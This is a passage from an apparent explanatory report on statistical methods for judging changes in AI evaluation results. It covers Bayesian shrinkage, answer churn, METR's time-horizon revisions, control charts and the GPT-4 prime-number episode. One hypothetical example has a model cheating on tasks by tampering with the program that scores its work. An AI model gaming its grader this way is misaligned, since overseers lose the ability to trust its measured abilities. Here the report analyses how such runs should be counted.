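The best estimate shrinks from 3 points to about 1.5, and its standard deviation falls from 1.9 to 1.4. The probability of any improvement is now 87%, and the probability of a material improvement is under 1%.

| Prior for the true change | Any improvement | Rise above 5 points |
|---|---|---|
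| No preference | 94% | 15% |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 4 | 92% | 7% |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 2 | 87% | 0.7% |
| Mean +3, standard deviation 2 | 98% | 8% |

The choice of prior has little effect on the probability that the model improved, but a very large effect on the probability that the improvement is material. Under the sceptical prior, the probability of a material rise was 0.6% before the test and 0.7% after it. The test could hardly have changed the decision of a board that adopted this prior. Before using any prior, a board should work out what that prior implies about the changes the board most wants to detect.

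Bowyer and colleagues give all accuracies equal weight before testing, which is itself an assumption. It implies a 90% chance that two models' accuracies differ by more than 5 points. That may be reasonable for two unrelated models, but it is far too high for a minor update.

### Priors from past changes

The most defensible prior is based on how much earlier updates changed the same score. Companies that run many A/B tests, in which some users see a new version of a product and others see the old one, already use this approach, called empirical Bayes. *Learning Across Experiments and Time* (2025) describes the standard version, which treats the true effects as draws from one normal distribution and estimates its mean and variance from past experiments.

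Suppose a developer has recorded the score changes from 12 earlier updates, and they average about zero with a variance of 7.8. Chance in the tests contributes 3.8 of this variance (the squared standard error), which leaves 4.0 for real differences between updates, or a standard deviation of 2 points. If the average had been +3, the developer should centre the prior at +3, as in the last row of the table.

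A prior estimated from past effects partly corrects for luck in results selected for being high, according to *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026). The past effects determine the amount of shrinkage, so an analyst cannot choose it to suit the current result.

Twelve cases are too few to estimate the standard deviation precisely, however. Its 95% interval in this example runs from under half a point to over 4 points, so the probability of a material rise ranges from practically zero to about 8%. *Valuing Winners* (2026) identifies this uncertainty as the method's main weakness when there are few cases to learn from. It adds that shrinkage can underestimate an option that really is far better than the rest, which in a test of dangerous skills is the option a safety board most needs to notice.

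The shape of the prior matters as much as its width. If the new version had gained 10 points, more than five standard errors, the sceptical normal prior would still cut the estimate to about 5. If the board instead allows a 10% chance that an update belongs to a rarer kind, whose effects have a standard deviation of 6 points, the estimate becomes 8.6. The small gain of 3 points still shrinks almost as much as under the normal prior, because a rare large effect isn't needed to explain it. *On Post-Selection Inference in A/B Tests* (2019) recommends heavy-tailed priors like this one for this reason, and calls the normal prior a strong assumption.

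Past updates also have to resemble the current one. *On Post-Selection Inference in A/B Tests* reports that experimenters sometimes doubt this, and a new training method would be a good reason to. Successive gains among the first four record-setting reasoning models in Epoch AI's index were 6.0, 2.0 and 2.4 points, but a prior based on a list of records would exaggerate the usual gain because the list leaves out every release that failed to set one.

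The results of Bayesian methods depend heavily on the prior, so Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, propose adjusting the shrinkage separately for each experiment. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) suggests basing the prior on the old version's answers to the same questions. With very few trials of the updated models, this ranked them more accurately than starting without those answers, but the advantage disappeared as trials accumulated. Such a prior also pulls the new version's estimated scores towards the old ones, which makes it a poor choice for finding out whether anything changed. A developer can avoid much of the argument over the prior by writing it down before the test and publishing the probabilities both with and without it.

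### Gains and losses behind the average

The 3-point rise in the running example combines 55 gains and 40 losses, so the churn (the share of questions that changed in either direction) is 19%. If most of the gains concern one dangerous procedure and the losses are scattered over harmless background facts, the hazard may have grown much more than a reader would infer from the average.

Researchers call the losses negative flips. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defined the negative flip rate as the share of all questions that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. In the example, this is 40 out of 500, or 8%. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) divided that rate by the new version's error rate. The result, 40 out of 175, or 23%, is the share of the new version's mistakes that the old version did not make.

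Many answers can flip between right and wrong even when average accuracy hardly changes. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) trained two generations of Meta's Llama model for the same tasks and compared them in *MUSCLE*. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a description continues, accuracy rose from 72.74% with Llama 1 to 72.91% with Llama 2, yet 10.27% of the questions flipped from right to wrong. These made up more than a third of Llama 2's errors. Random answers can't explain the flips, because the scoring picks the option to which the model gives the highest probability, but some may still come from chance in training. Flips from right to wrong were rarer when the gain was large. Microsoft's Phi model rose from 32% to 70% on the same test, and only 2.5% of the questions went from right to wrong.

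Guessing also produces flips on multiple-choice tests. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, estimate how many. They assume that a model which doesn't know the answer picks one of the k options at random:

expected chance losses = (1 − old accuracy) / (k − 1) × (1 − new accuracy)

With four options, the running example would have chance losses of 0.38 / 3 × 0.35, or 4.4% of the questions, and equal chance gains. Subtracting them leaves real losses of 3.6% and real gains of 6.6%, so the churn falls from 19% to about 10% while the net rise stays at 3 points. (The paper's example, a fall from 80% to 70% with four options, puts the adjusted loss at about 6%, but the formula gives 8%.) The correction assumes that the two versions guess independently, and it removes too much if they tend to make the same guess.

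Harmon and colleagues applied it to almost 30 combinations of model and further training, on 12 benchmarks. Losses were mostly low to moderate and were highest on questions about culture and general knowledge. Training in step-by-step reasoning brought large gains in mathematics and logic. They argue that averaging is especially misleading for knowledge, since remembering one American president doesn't make up for forgetting another.

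### The reliable change index

A single answer from each version can't show whether a flip was luck. Clinical psychologists have a similar problem when a patient's score improves after therapy, and they use the reliable change index:

reliable change index = (score after − score before) / standard error of the difference

The reliable change index is the change in a score divided by the standard error of that change. A change counts as reliable if the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) applies this test to people's scores on a questionnaire. It calculates the standard error from the spread of scores across people and the questionnaire's reliability, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how consistently its items agree.

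Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, applied the index to test questions instead of people. The study used 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, 500 each in physics, law, psychology and economics, and collected ten answers to every question from each model at a temperature of 0.7. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3 (38.6% against 37.0%), but it did reliably better on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3%. Qwen 3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 and did reliably better on 15.3% of the questions and reliably worse on 12.7%.

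The standard error in the Llama comparison is too small for many of these questions. Cacioli uses 0.085 for every question, so a shift of two answers in ten counts as reliable. But if a model answers a question correctly half the time, the share of correct answers in ten attempts has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 10), or 0.16, and the difference between two versions has a standard error of 0.22. Even if nothing had changed, two sets of ten answers to such a question would differ by two or more correct answers about half the time, instead of the intended 5%. A standard error of 0.085 is right only for questions that a model gets right about 4% or 96% of the time. It is this low because it averages over the whole test, which includes many questions with no noise because the model always gets them right or always gets them wrong.

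The paper's counts for Llama also conflict. The two percentages amount to 426 questions out of 2,000, while another part of the paper gives 321 improvements and 270 losses, a total of 591. Cacioli shuffled the version labels 1,000 times to estimate how many improvements chance could produce, and the 95th percentile was 229. If the count of 321 is correct, chance could have produced up to 229 of those improvements, but if 11.0% is correct, there were only 220 improvements, which is no more than chance could produce.

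The shuffling may not measure noise in any case. If each shuffle kept a question's ten answers together and swapped the two versions at random, large changes would stay large and only their direction would vary. An average shuffle would then produce 213 improvements among the 426 changed questions, and the 95th percentile would be about 230, almost exactly the published figure. The same calculation reproduces the figure of 299 for Qwen. Such a shuffle can show whether gains outnumber losses, but not whether either is more than noise.

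Some of the churn is nevertheless real. Half of the 426 Llama questions moved by at least five answers in ten, and an unchanged question would move that much at most 4% of the time. Excluding questions that were at 0% or 100% for both versions leaves 952, so chance could explain about 40 such moves, leaving more than 170 questions, or nearly 9% of the test. The evidence is stronger for Qwen, because half of its 560 changed questions moved by at least nine answers in ten. Both comparisons involve small models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the rates may differ for larger ones.

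Cacioli also reports that comparing one answer from each version, at temperature zero, missed 42% of the reliable changes in the Llama pair. Since many of those "reliable" changes may be noise, the true share could be quite different. Single runs are still unreliable, including for comparisons between models. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025), a single run favoured one model on 41 of 80 prompts, which made the two look interchangeable. Repeated runs showed a probable preference for that model on 23 prompts, for the other on about 20, and no consistent winner on the rest.

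The paper recommends at least three answers per question, because the reliability figure is already high at that number. But the figure is high mainly because some questions are much harder than others, so it is a poor guide to how precisely three answers measure any one question. An evaluator needs about 95 answers from each version to detect a shift from 40% to 60% on a single question with 80% power. Changes by subject are much easier to establish. In Cacioli's data, Llama 3.1 scored lower than its predecessor in physics but higher in the other three subjects, and Qwen 3 scored lower only in law. A developer that used Llama for physics would have been better off with the old version, even though the new one scored higher overall.

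## Did the model change, or the test?

The Llama and Qwen comparisons above each tested two versions of a model on the same questions. Evaluators often lack such matched results because they replaced the test between models. The difference between the old model's score on the old test and the new model's score on the new test then reflects changes in both the model and the test. To separate the two effects, an evaluator can run the old model on the new test.

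METR did this in January 2026, when it replaced the set of software tasks behind its time horizons. Its announcement of the new set, which METR calls Time Horizon 1.1, gives these 50% horizons for two OpenAI models:

| | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |

Someone who had only o3's old figure and GPT-5's new one would see a rise from 94 to 214 minutes, a factor of 2.28. But o3's own horizon rose by a factor of 1.29 when only the test changed. The rest is the model part:

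214 / 94 = (121 / 94) × (214 / 121) = 1.29 × 1.77

For scores in percentage points, the two parts add instead of multiplying.

An evaluator can also split the change using GPT-5's result on the old tasks, where its horizon was 1.47 times o3's. That leaves a factor of 1.55 for the change of test. Both splits are valid, and they differ because the change of test lengthened GPT-5's horizon more than o3's. An evaluator with results for both models on both tests can publish both splits or their geometric means (1.61 for the model and 1.41 for the test). These factors are also imprecise, since the 95% interval for o3's horizon on the new test alone runs from 74 to 201 minutes.

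Rerunning old models isn't always possible. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Of the other 19, some were no longer publicly available, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed a substantially different harness, and others had been too far behind the best models to affect the trend. An evaluator who expects to change a test should therefore run the current models on the new version before their developers withdraw them.

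### From success rates to a time horizon

METR's horizons depend on a fitted curve as well as on the tasks, so they can change when the analysis does. The curve is the one given earlier for the odds of success, rearranged so that the horizon is one of its two parameters:

ln(odds of success) = β × (ln h − ln t)

Here t is the task length, h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope of the curve. Solving the equation for t gives the horizon at any other success rate p:

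horizon at success rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For the 80% horizon, the term in brackets is 1/4. METR's fit for Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and a slope of about 0.6, which gives an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. With a slope of 1, the 80% horizon would be 3 hours.

METR fits h and β separately for each model, choosing the values that make that model's successes and failures most probable. It weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so that twenty similar tasks don't count as twenty independent ones. To get the 95% interval, METR redraws task families, tasks and attempts at random many times and refits the curve each time.

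### The January 2026 task suite

Time Horizon 1.1 has 228 tasks, up from 170 in its predecessor. METR added 73, removed 15 and changed the definition or the estimated human time of 53 others. Most of the removed or changed tasks had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or an easy way to cheat. The number of tasks that take a human eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

Claude Opus 4.5's horizon rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes, although the model was the same. Its interval also narrowed. The upper limit fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate, because the additional long tasks gave METR more evidence about where the model begins to fail.

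METR changed its harness at the same time, from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, a public package from UK AISI. Running several models on the old tasks with both packages separated the effect of the harness from that of the tasks:

| 50% horizon in minutes | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 60 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 121 |
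| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | 320 |

For o3, switching to the new harness lowered the measured time horizon by 17%, and switching to the new tasks then raised it by 55%. METR compared scores task by task and found that o3 and an older model, GPT-4o, did significantly better with Vivaria, the old harness. On the new tasks, however, o3's horizon was 116 minutes with Vivaria and 119 with Inspect, the new harness, so switching to Inspect doesn't lower the horizon by a fixed 17%. METR attributes most of the revisions to the tasks and to chance, and only a small share to the harness. Still, for the five models it ran on the old tasks with both harnesses, the horizon rose or fell by an average of 20%, partly because of chance variation between runs.

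The choice of tasks matters so much because a model with a 50% success rate seldom has a 50% chance on every task. According to METR's page of current measurements, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third of tasks that take 90 minutes to 3 hours, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. Replacing a few tasks that a model always fails with tasks of the same length that it always passes would lengthen its time horizon without any change in the model.

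METR says that the new horizons generally lie within the old 95% intervals. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because those intervals allow for the chance variation from drawing an entirely new set of tasks. The two suites share most of their tasks, and the variation from the shared tasks cancels out when the results are compared. GPT-5's new horizon of 214 minutes is inside its old interval of 68 to 281 minutes, but it is still 55% longer than the old horizon.

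### The March 2026 correction

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The software had scored each curve by how well it fit the data, minus a penalty proportional to β². Statisticians often use such a penalty, called regularisation, to stop a curve from fitting random noise, but this one made every curve a little too flat.

The correction cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. Claude Opus 4.6's fell from the 14 hours 30 minutes METR had reported in February to 11 hours 59 minutes. The penalty had lengthened the 50% horizons of recent models, but it had tended to shorten those of the weakest models and had lowered 80% horizons generally. No model had attempted any new tasks, so the change was purely a revision. METR has kept the penalty in its code but made it too small to matter.

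A mistake in one setting could change the highest results on the chart by a fifth because the strongest models were close to the limit of what the tasks could measure. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the January suite nearly saturated.

### Why estimates near the ceiling move most

Suppose the longest tasks in a test take a human eight hours. One model passes half of them, so its 50% horizon is eight hours whatever the slope of the curve. A stronger model passes 80% of them. Its horizon must be longer than eight hours, but the test has no tasks on which the model fails half the time, and the formula has to supply the rest:

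| Slope β | 50% horizon of the weaker model | 50% horizon of the stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 8 hours | 58 hours |
| 0.6 | 8 hours | 81 hours |
| 0.5 | 8 hours | 128 hours |

The two models took the same test, but the stronger one's horizon more than doubles when the curve's slope falls from 0.7 to 0.5. A penalty that flattens the curve therefore distorts the horizon estimates most for the strongest models.

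Claude Opus 4.6 had a milder version of this problem. With a horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6, the curve doesn't fall to a 20% success rate until tasks reach about 120 hours. METR's suite has no task longer than 30 hours, so the evidence covers the upper half of the curve well but the lower half badly. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports a 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours for this model and explains that its success on some of the hardest tasks made an upper limit difficult to set. METR has warned on its page since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

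### Other ways to calculate the same horizon

After finding one mistake, METR checked how much other defensible choices would have changed its results. Its sensitivity analysis, published in March 2026, focuses on Claude Opus 4.6, then the model with the longest horizon. For two figures in the table, METR gives only an approximate value or a percentage change from another figure.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | Change from the corrected figure |
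|---|---|---|
| With the mistaken penalty | 14 h 30 min | +21% |
| Corrected | 11 h 59 min | – |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as passed | about 9 h | −25% |
| One slope for all models | about 8 h 20 min | −30% |
| Adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min | −36% |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | −40% |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in task lengths | 5 h 20 min | −55% |

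The third row looks paradoxical because a better record produces a shorter 50% horizon. Models occasionally fail very short tasks, even though the fitted curve predicts almost certain success on them. A few failures where the curve predicts 99.9% success worsen the fit so much that the whole curve has to flatten, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. Without those failures, the curve can be steeper, so the 50% horizon shortens while the 80% horizon almost doubles, to more than two hours.

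METR tried several curves that are less sensitive to such failures. Some allow a small chance of failure on even the easiest task, and others make no assumption about the curve's exact shape. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. METR then left out one family of tasks at a time and predicted the results from the rest. The original curve with one slope shared by all models gave the most accurate predictions. Fithian and Nguyen later confirmed this on METR's data, where the shared slope beat separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures of accuracy. This is a good reason to take the 8 hour 20 minute figure seriously.

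Errors in the task lengths have a similar effect. METR estimates that 80% of human attempts take between a third of a task's true length and three times that length. When nobody has completed a task under timed conditions, a researcher estimates its length, and 80% of those estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. Only five of the 31 longest tasks in the January suite had measured human times. The tasks that appear longest are likely to include many whose length METR overestimated, for the same reason that the best of ten runs tends to be a lucky one. A model that passes an overestimated task gets credit for longer work than it did.

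To estimate the size of this effect, METR added more random error to the task lengths, refitted the curve 200 times at each level of error, and extended the trend back to the point of no error. For Claude Opus 4.6, this suggested that the time horizon would fall by 25–40%, depending on the tasks included. The method extrapolates beyond the data, and METR can't rule out a true effect anywhere from nothing to 60%. A simpler check, which treated every task over eight hours as an eight-hour task, reduced recent horizons by 10–15%.

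The reductions in the table shouldn't all be added, because several of them correct the same distortion. After the adjustment for errors in task lengths, the original curve gives 7 hours 38 minutes and the shared slope gives 7 hours 51 minutes, so most of the difference between them disappears.

The table also doesn't prove that METR's figure is too high. ErnestScribbler's adjustment for people who tried a task and failed made the horizons longer, and METR didn't include it in its own checks. METR thinks the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than any of these choices, often a factor of two in either direction.

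### Public and private tasks

About 15% of the tasks in the January suite are public, and developers could have trained a model on them, deliberately or not. METR therefore recalculated the horizons from the private tasks alone. Most 50% horizons changed by no more than 5–10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Almost all of the difference came from RE-Bench, a set of five public machine-learning research tasks. On the four tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 had failed at least half the time, its success rates were 0%, 25%, 25% and 50%. Claude Opus 4.6's success rates on the same tasks were 100%, 100%, 86% and 100%.

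METR concludes that the gap is probably explained by one model, Claude Opus 4.6, legitimately succeeding on a handful of tasks, though a safety board could easily read it as evidence of leaked answers. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. In RE-Bench tasks, a model has to make something run faster or score better, and Claude Opus 4.6 is good at such work elsewhere too.

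That is the more likely explanation, but the private-only figure can't establish it. Removing the public tasks removed every RE-Bench task, which changed the kind of work tested as well as the risk of leaked answers. New, private optimisation tasks would separate the two effects. If Claude Opus 4.6 did as well on those as on the RE-Bench tasks, the board could rule out leaked answers, but the 12-hour figure would still depend heavily on one kind of task.

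### The November 2026 suite

METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some of the new tasks would take a human far longer than any in the earlier suite, and some are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review.

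Longer tasks address the ceiling because they can show where strong models fail. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information for the claim that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a human about a working week. This is third-hand, so the figure may be missing some qualifications. Even if it is right, dividing 40 hours by Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours would not measure progress, because the two figures come from different suites, and the January change alone lengthened GPT-5's horizon by more than half. The comparison needs at least one model that METR measured on both suites.

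Mixing the open-ended tasks into a single average with programming tasks could lower the score even if the models had improved at everything the old test measured. In one open-ended task, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. In another, the models graded philosophical arguments less well than humans did. An evaluator who adds a new kind of task should report its results separately until older models have attempted it too.

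### Corrected answers and rules for cheating

Correcting a test can also have its largest effect near the ceiling. Suppose a mathematics test has 100 problems and the answer key is wrong on ten of them. (The numbers here and in the next example are invented.) No model can score above 90% unless it makes some of the same mistakes as the key. A weak model scores 30%, and a strong one 88%. If the evaluator deletes the ten faulty problems, the weak model has 30 right out of 90, or 33%, and the strong one 88 out of 90, or 98%. The correction adds 3 points to the weak model's score and 10 to the strong model's. The strong model had seemed to have room for improvement, but it now has almost none left on this test.

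The evaluator can work all this out from stored answers, but if problems are reworded, the models have to attempt them again. Stored answers also make it easy to revise every earlier model's score at once, so the correction doesn't look like a sudden gain by the next model.

Rules for cheating can change a result as much as a corrected key. Suppose a model attempts 40 tasks of eight hours each and passes 20, but a review finds that it cheated on 8 of the 20, for example by tampering with the program that scores its work. With a slope of 0.6, three reasonable rules give three horizons:

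| Treatment of the 8 cheating runs | Success rate | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as passed | 20 of 40, or 50% | 8 hours |
| Leave them out | 12 of 32, or 38% | 3.4 hours |
| Count them as failed | 12 of 40, or 30% | 2 hours |

Counting the runs in which the model cheated as passed shows what the scoring program would have accepted, and counting them as failed shows how often the model did the work honestly. An evaluator who leaves them out assumes that, without cheating, the model would have passed those tasks as often as the others. A safety board should see all three results, because a model that cheated might have been able to do the task properly, and the 2-hour figure would then understate its ability. If an evaluator applies one rule to the old model and another to the new one, the difference between their time horizons may come entirely from the change of rule.

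### Measuring revisions

Government statistical offices publish a first estimate of a country's output before they have all the data from companies and tax authorities, then revise it as the data arrive. Economists have therefore developed simple statistics for a series of revisions, where each revision is the later figure minus the earlier one.

The mean revision is the average of all revisions with their signs kept. If it is clearly above or below zero, the first estimates are biased, and readers can expect the next estimate to be revised in the same direction. The mean absolute revision ignores the signs and gives the typical size of a revision. A series can have a mean revision of zero and still be unreliable if large increases and large cuts cancel out.

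METR's announcement of the January suite gives old and new horizons for seven models:

| Model | Old suite (minutes) | New suite (minutes) | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |

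mean revision = (11 + 55 + 29 + 18 + 7 − 57 − 35) / 7 = +4%

mean absolute revision = (11 + 55 + 29 + 18 + 7 + 57 + 35) / 7 = 30%

Percentages treat rises and falls unequally, since it takes a 100% rise to undo a 50% fall. Using logarithms avoids this and gives a mean revision of −4% instead of +4%. The typical change is a factor of 1.4. With only seven models, the 95% interval for the mean revision runs from about −37% to +46%, so these figures give no evidence of an overall bias in either direction.

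The horizon rose for all five newer models, by 24% on average, and fell for both versions of GPT-4, by 46% on average. The new suite therefore made progress since 2023 look faster, even though the average horizon hardly changed.

The mean absolute revision is the more useful figure for a reader of METR's chart. If a new model's horizon on a new suite is 30% longer than its predecessor's on the old one, changing the suite alone has typically produced a gap at least that large.

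### News and noise

*News or Noise* (Mankiw and Shapiro, 1986) presents a test that distinguishes between two explanations for why official estimates of American output change after they are first published.

A revision is news if the first estimate was the best possible with the information available at the time, and the later one reflects information that nobody had yet. The revision then can't be predicted from the first estimate, because a statistician who could predict it would have published a better first estimate. The revised figures also vary more than the first ones, because they include the effects of the new information.

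A revision removes noise if the first estimate was the true value plus a random error. High first estimates then tend to contain upward errors and fall when revised, while low ones tend to rise. The first estimates vary more than the revised ones, and the revision is correlated with the first estimate but not with the revised one.

The test is to correlate the revisions with the first estimates and then with the revised ones. A correlation of zero with the first estimates points to news, and a correlation of zero with the revised ones points to noise. Mankiw and Shapiro found that the revisions to American output were large but unpredictable, which pointed to news. Readers can take a first estimate at face value if revisions are news, but should shrink it towards the average if revisions remove noise.

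METR's seven revisions fit neither explanation. Long horizons became longer and short ones shorter. On a log scale, the revisions have a correlation of 0.85 with the old horizons and 0.91 with the new ones. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 54 times as long as the first GPT-4's on the old suite and 91 times as long on the new one. Seven models in two clusters are too few for a firm test, but random error in the old figures would have tended to produce the opposite pattern.

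A likely reason is that the two suites don't measure quite the same thing. Mankiw and Shapiro's test assumes that both figures are estimates of one true value, such as a country's output in a given quarter. METR believes that its new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so part of the January revision is a change in the quantity being measured. No adjustment based on the old horizons alone could have reliably predicted that change, and detecting it requires measuring the same models on both suites.

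The March correction worked in the opposite direction, shortening the longest horizons most and tending to lengthen the shortest. On Mankiw and Shapiro's test, this would look like the removal of noise, but the cause was a systematic mistake. An evaluator who finds such a pattern should check the analysis code before blaming chance, because more runs would average out random errors but would not have removed METR's penalty.

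## When does a series of results show a real shift?

An evaluator who looks at many results in a row has many chances to see a change that isn't real. The evaluator can also miss a slow decline if each result looks normal on its own. Both problems affect repeated checks of one deployed model and charts of progress across successive models.

### Twenty checks of one model

Suppose an evaluator tests a deployed model 20 times. The model never changes, and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the checks are independent:

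probability of at least one false alarm = 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

Someone who checks every week for a year has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm. The same arithmetic applies to an evaluator who runs 20 different tests on a new version and reports only the one whose result changed.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% chance of a false alarm equally among the 20 checks. Each check then has a 0.25% chance, and the threshold rises from about 2 standard errors to about 3. This makes real changes easier to miss. A single check detects a true change of 2.8 standard errors 80% of the time at the usual threshold, but only 41% of the time at the higher one.

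Evaluators often compare every new result with the same baseline, so the comparisons are not independent. If the baseline run scored high by chance, most later runs will look like declines, and an evaluator may think that several low results confirm each other. Averaging several baseline runs reduces this problem.

### Control charts and cumulative sums

Manufacturers faced the same problem before AI evaluators did. In the 1920s, the engineer Walter Shewhart devised the control chart, which plots each result against a centre line and two limits, usually three standard deviations above and below it. Results inside the limits count as ordinary variation, and a result outside them prompts a search for a cause.

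For example, suppose a model averages 62% on 500 questions, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. Bjarnason and colleagues found that median on a test of that size. The questions are the same each week, so only the variation between runs matters. Limits three standard deviations from the average are 57.5% and 66.5%. An unchanged model would cross one of them about once in 370 checks, so the chance of a false alarm in 20 checks is back to about 5%.

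The chart detects sudden large changes well but is slow to detect small lasting ones. If the model's true average fell by 1.5 points, the chart would take 44 checks on average to give an alarm, which is most of a year if the checks are weekly.

A cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, detects small changes faster because it adds up the shortfalls from week to week. The evaluator subtracts a small allowance each time, usually half of the change worth detecting, so that ordinary variation doesn't accumulate. The sum never goes below zero:

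new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + 62 − score − 0.75)

The alarm goes off when the sum passes 6 points, or four standard deviations. In this invented series, the model gets worse after week 3:

| Week | Score | 62 − score − 0.75 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.4% | −1.15 | 0 |
| 2 | 61.0% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 62.8% | −1.55 | 0 |
| 4 | 60.2% | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 61.4% | −0.15 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 59.4% | 1.85 | 2.75 |
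| 7 | 60.8% | 0.45 | 3.20 |
| 8 | 59.8% | 1.45 | 4.65 |
| 9 | 61.0% | 0.25 | 4.90 |
| 10 | 59.6% | 1.65 | 6.55 (alarm) |

No score came near the lower limit of 57.5%, so a control chart would have given no alarm. The sum in the table was last at zero in week 3, which suggests that the decline began around then. With these settings, a fall of 1.5 points triggers an alarm after about 8 checks on average, and an unchanged model triggers a false alarm about once in 335 checks. A safety team watching for rises in a hazardous skill needs a second sum with the signs reversed.

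Cumulative sums are sensitive to a wrong baseline. If the model's true average had been 61.25% all along, instead of the assumed 62%, the sum would give a false alarm after about 27 checks. Ten baseline runs would estimate the average with a standard error of half a point, which is barely enough here.

### Looking at the data as they arrive

An evaluator may also keep adding answers to a single comparison and test the total after each batch. Each total includes the earlier answers, so the chance of a false alarm grows with each test, but more slowly than with independent checks. *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (Armitage, McPherson and Rowe, 1969) reports that testing at the 5% level after every batch gives a false alarm 14% of the time with 5 batches, 19% with 10 and 25% with 20.

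Medical researchers usually decide in advance how many times they will check the results and raise the threshold for evidence accordingly. Other tests stay valid however often researchers check the results. One such test works like a bet against the claim that nothing has changed.

Suppose a provider keeps a pinned copy of its model, and an evaluator asks the copy and the live service the same questions. The evaluator starts with an imaginary stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.2 whenever only the pinned copy answers correctly, and multiplies it by 0.8 whenever only the live service does. If the two are equally good, these outcomes are equally likely, so the average multiplier is 1 and the stake has no tendency to grow. A theorem Jean Ville proved in 1939 implies that the stake then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20.

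After 41 losses and 20 gains, the stake is 1.2⁴¹ × 0.8²⁰ = 20.3, and the evaluator can declare a decline. A one-sided sign test at a single planned look would have needed only 38 losses out of 61. The three extra losses are needed because the evaluator can stop at any time. The guarantee fails if related questions tend to change together, so an evaluator should count each related group once.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

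A series can show a real shift that readers then misunderstand. In July 2023, many users were complaining that OpenAI's GPT-4 had become worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the model's March and June versions on several tasks. When asked whether a number was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. With 500 questions, the standard error of each score was under 1 point, so chance could not explain the fall.

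But all 500 numbers were prime. In *Is GPT-4 Getting Worse over Time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) also tested composite numbers, and reported that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version "composite". In their view, neither version was working out the answer. The model's default guess had changed, which is a change in behaviour but not in ability.

They made a similar objection to a programming test, in which the share of GPT-4's answers that ran without editing had fallen from 52% to 10%. The June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, and the test counted answers with these marks as failures. When Chen and colleagues later removed the extra text, the June version passed 70% of the problems, more than the March version had.

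Chen and colleagues also repeated the number test with 500 primes and 500 composites, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. A model that called every number composite would score 50%, so the June result fits Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation well. The March result is harder to explain this way, because a model that always answered "prime" would also score 50%. The March version seems to have worked out many of the answers. Chen and colleagues partly attribute the fall to the June version less often following the instruction to reason step by step.

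What a customer should do depends on whether the model's behaviour or its ability has changed. If a business had built a product on GPT-4 with that exact prompt, its product got worse in June regardless of what the model could still do. But the result was weak evidence that OpenAI had made GPT-4 less capable, and a different prompt might have restored much of the performance. An evaluator who sees such a shift should try other prompts and a balanced set of questions before deciding whether behaviour or ability has changed.

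### Faults that Anthropic's evaluations missed

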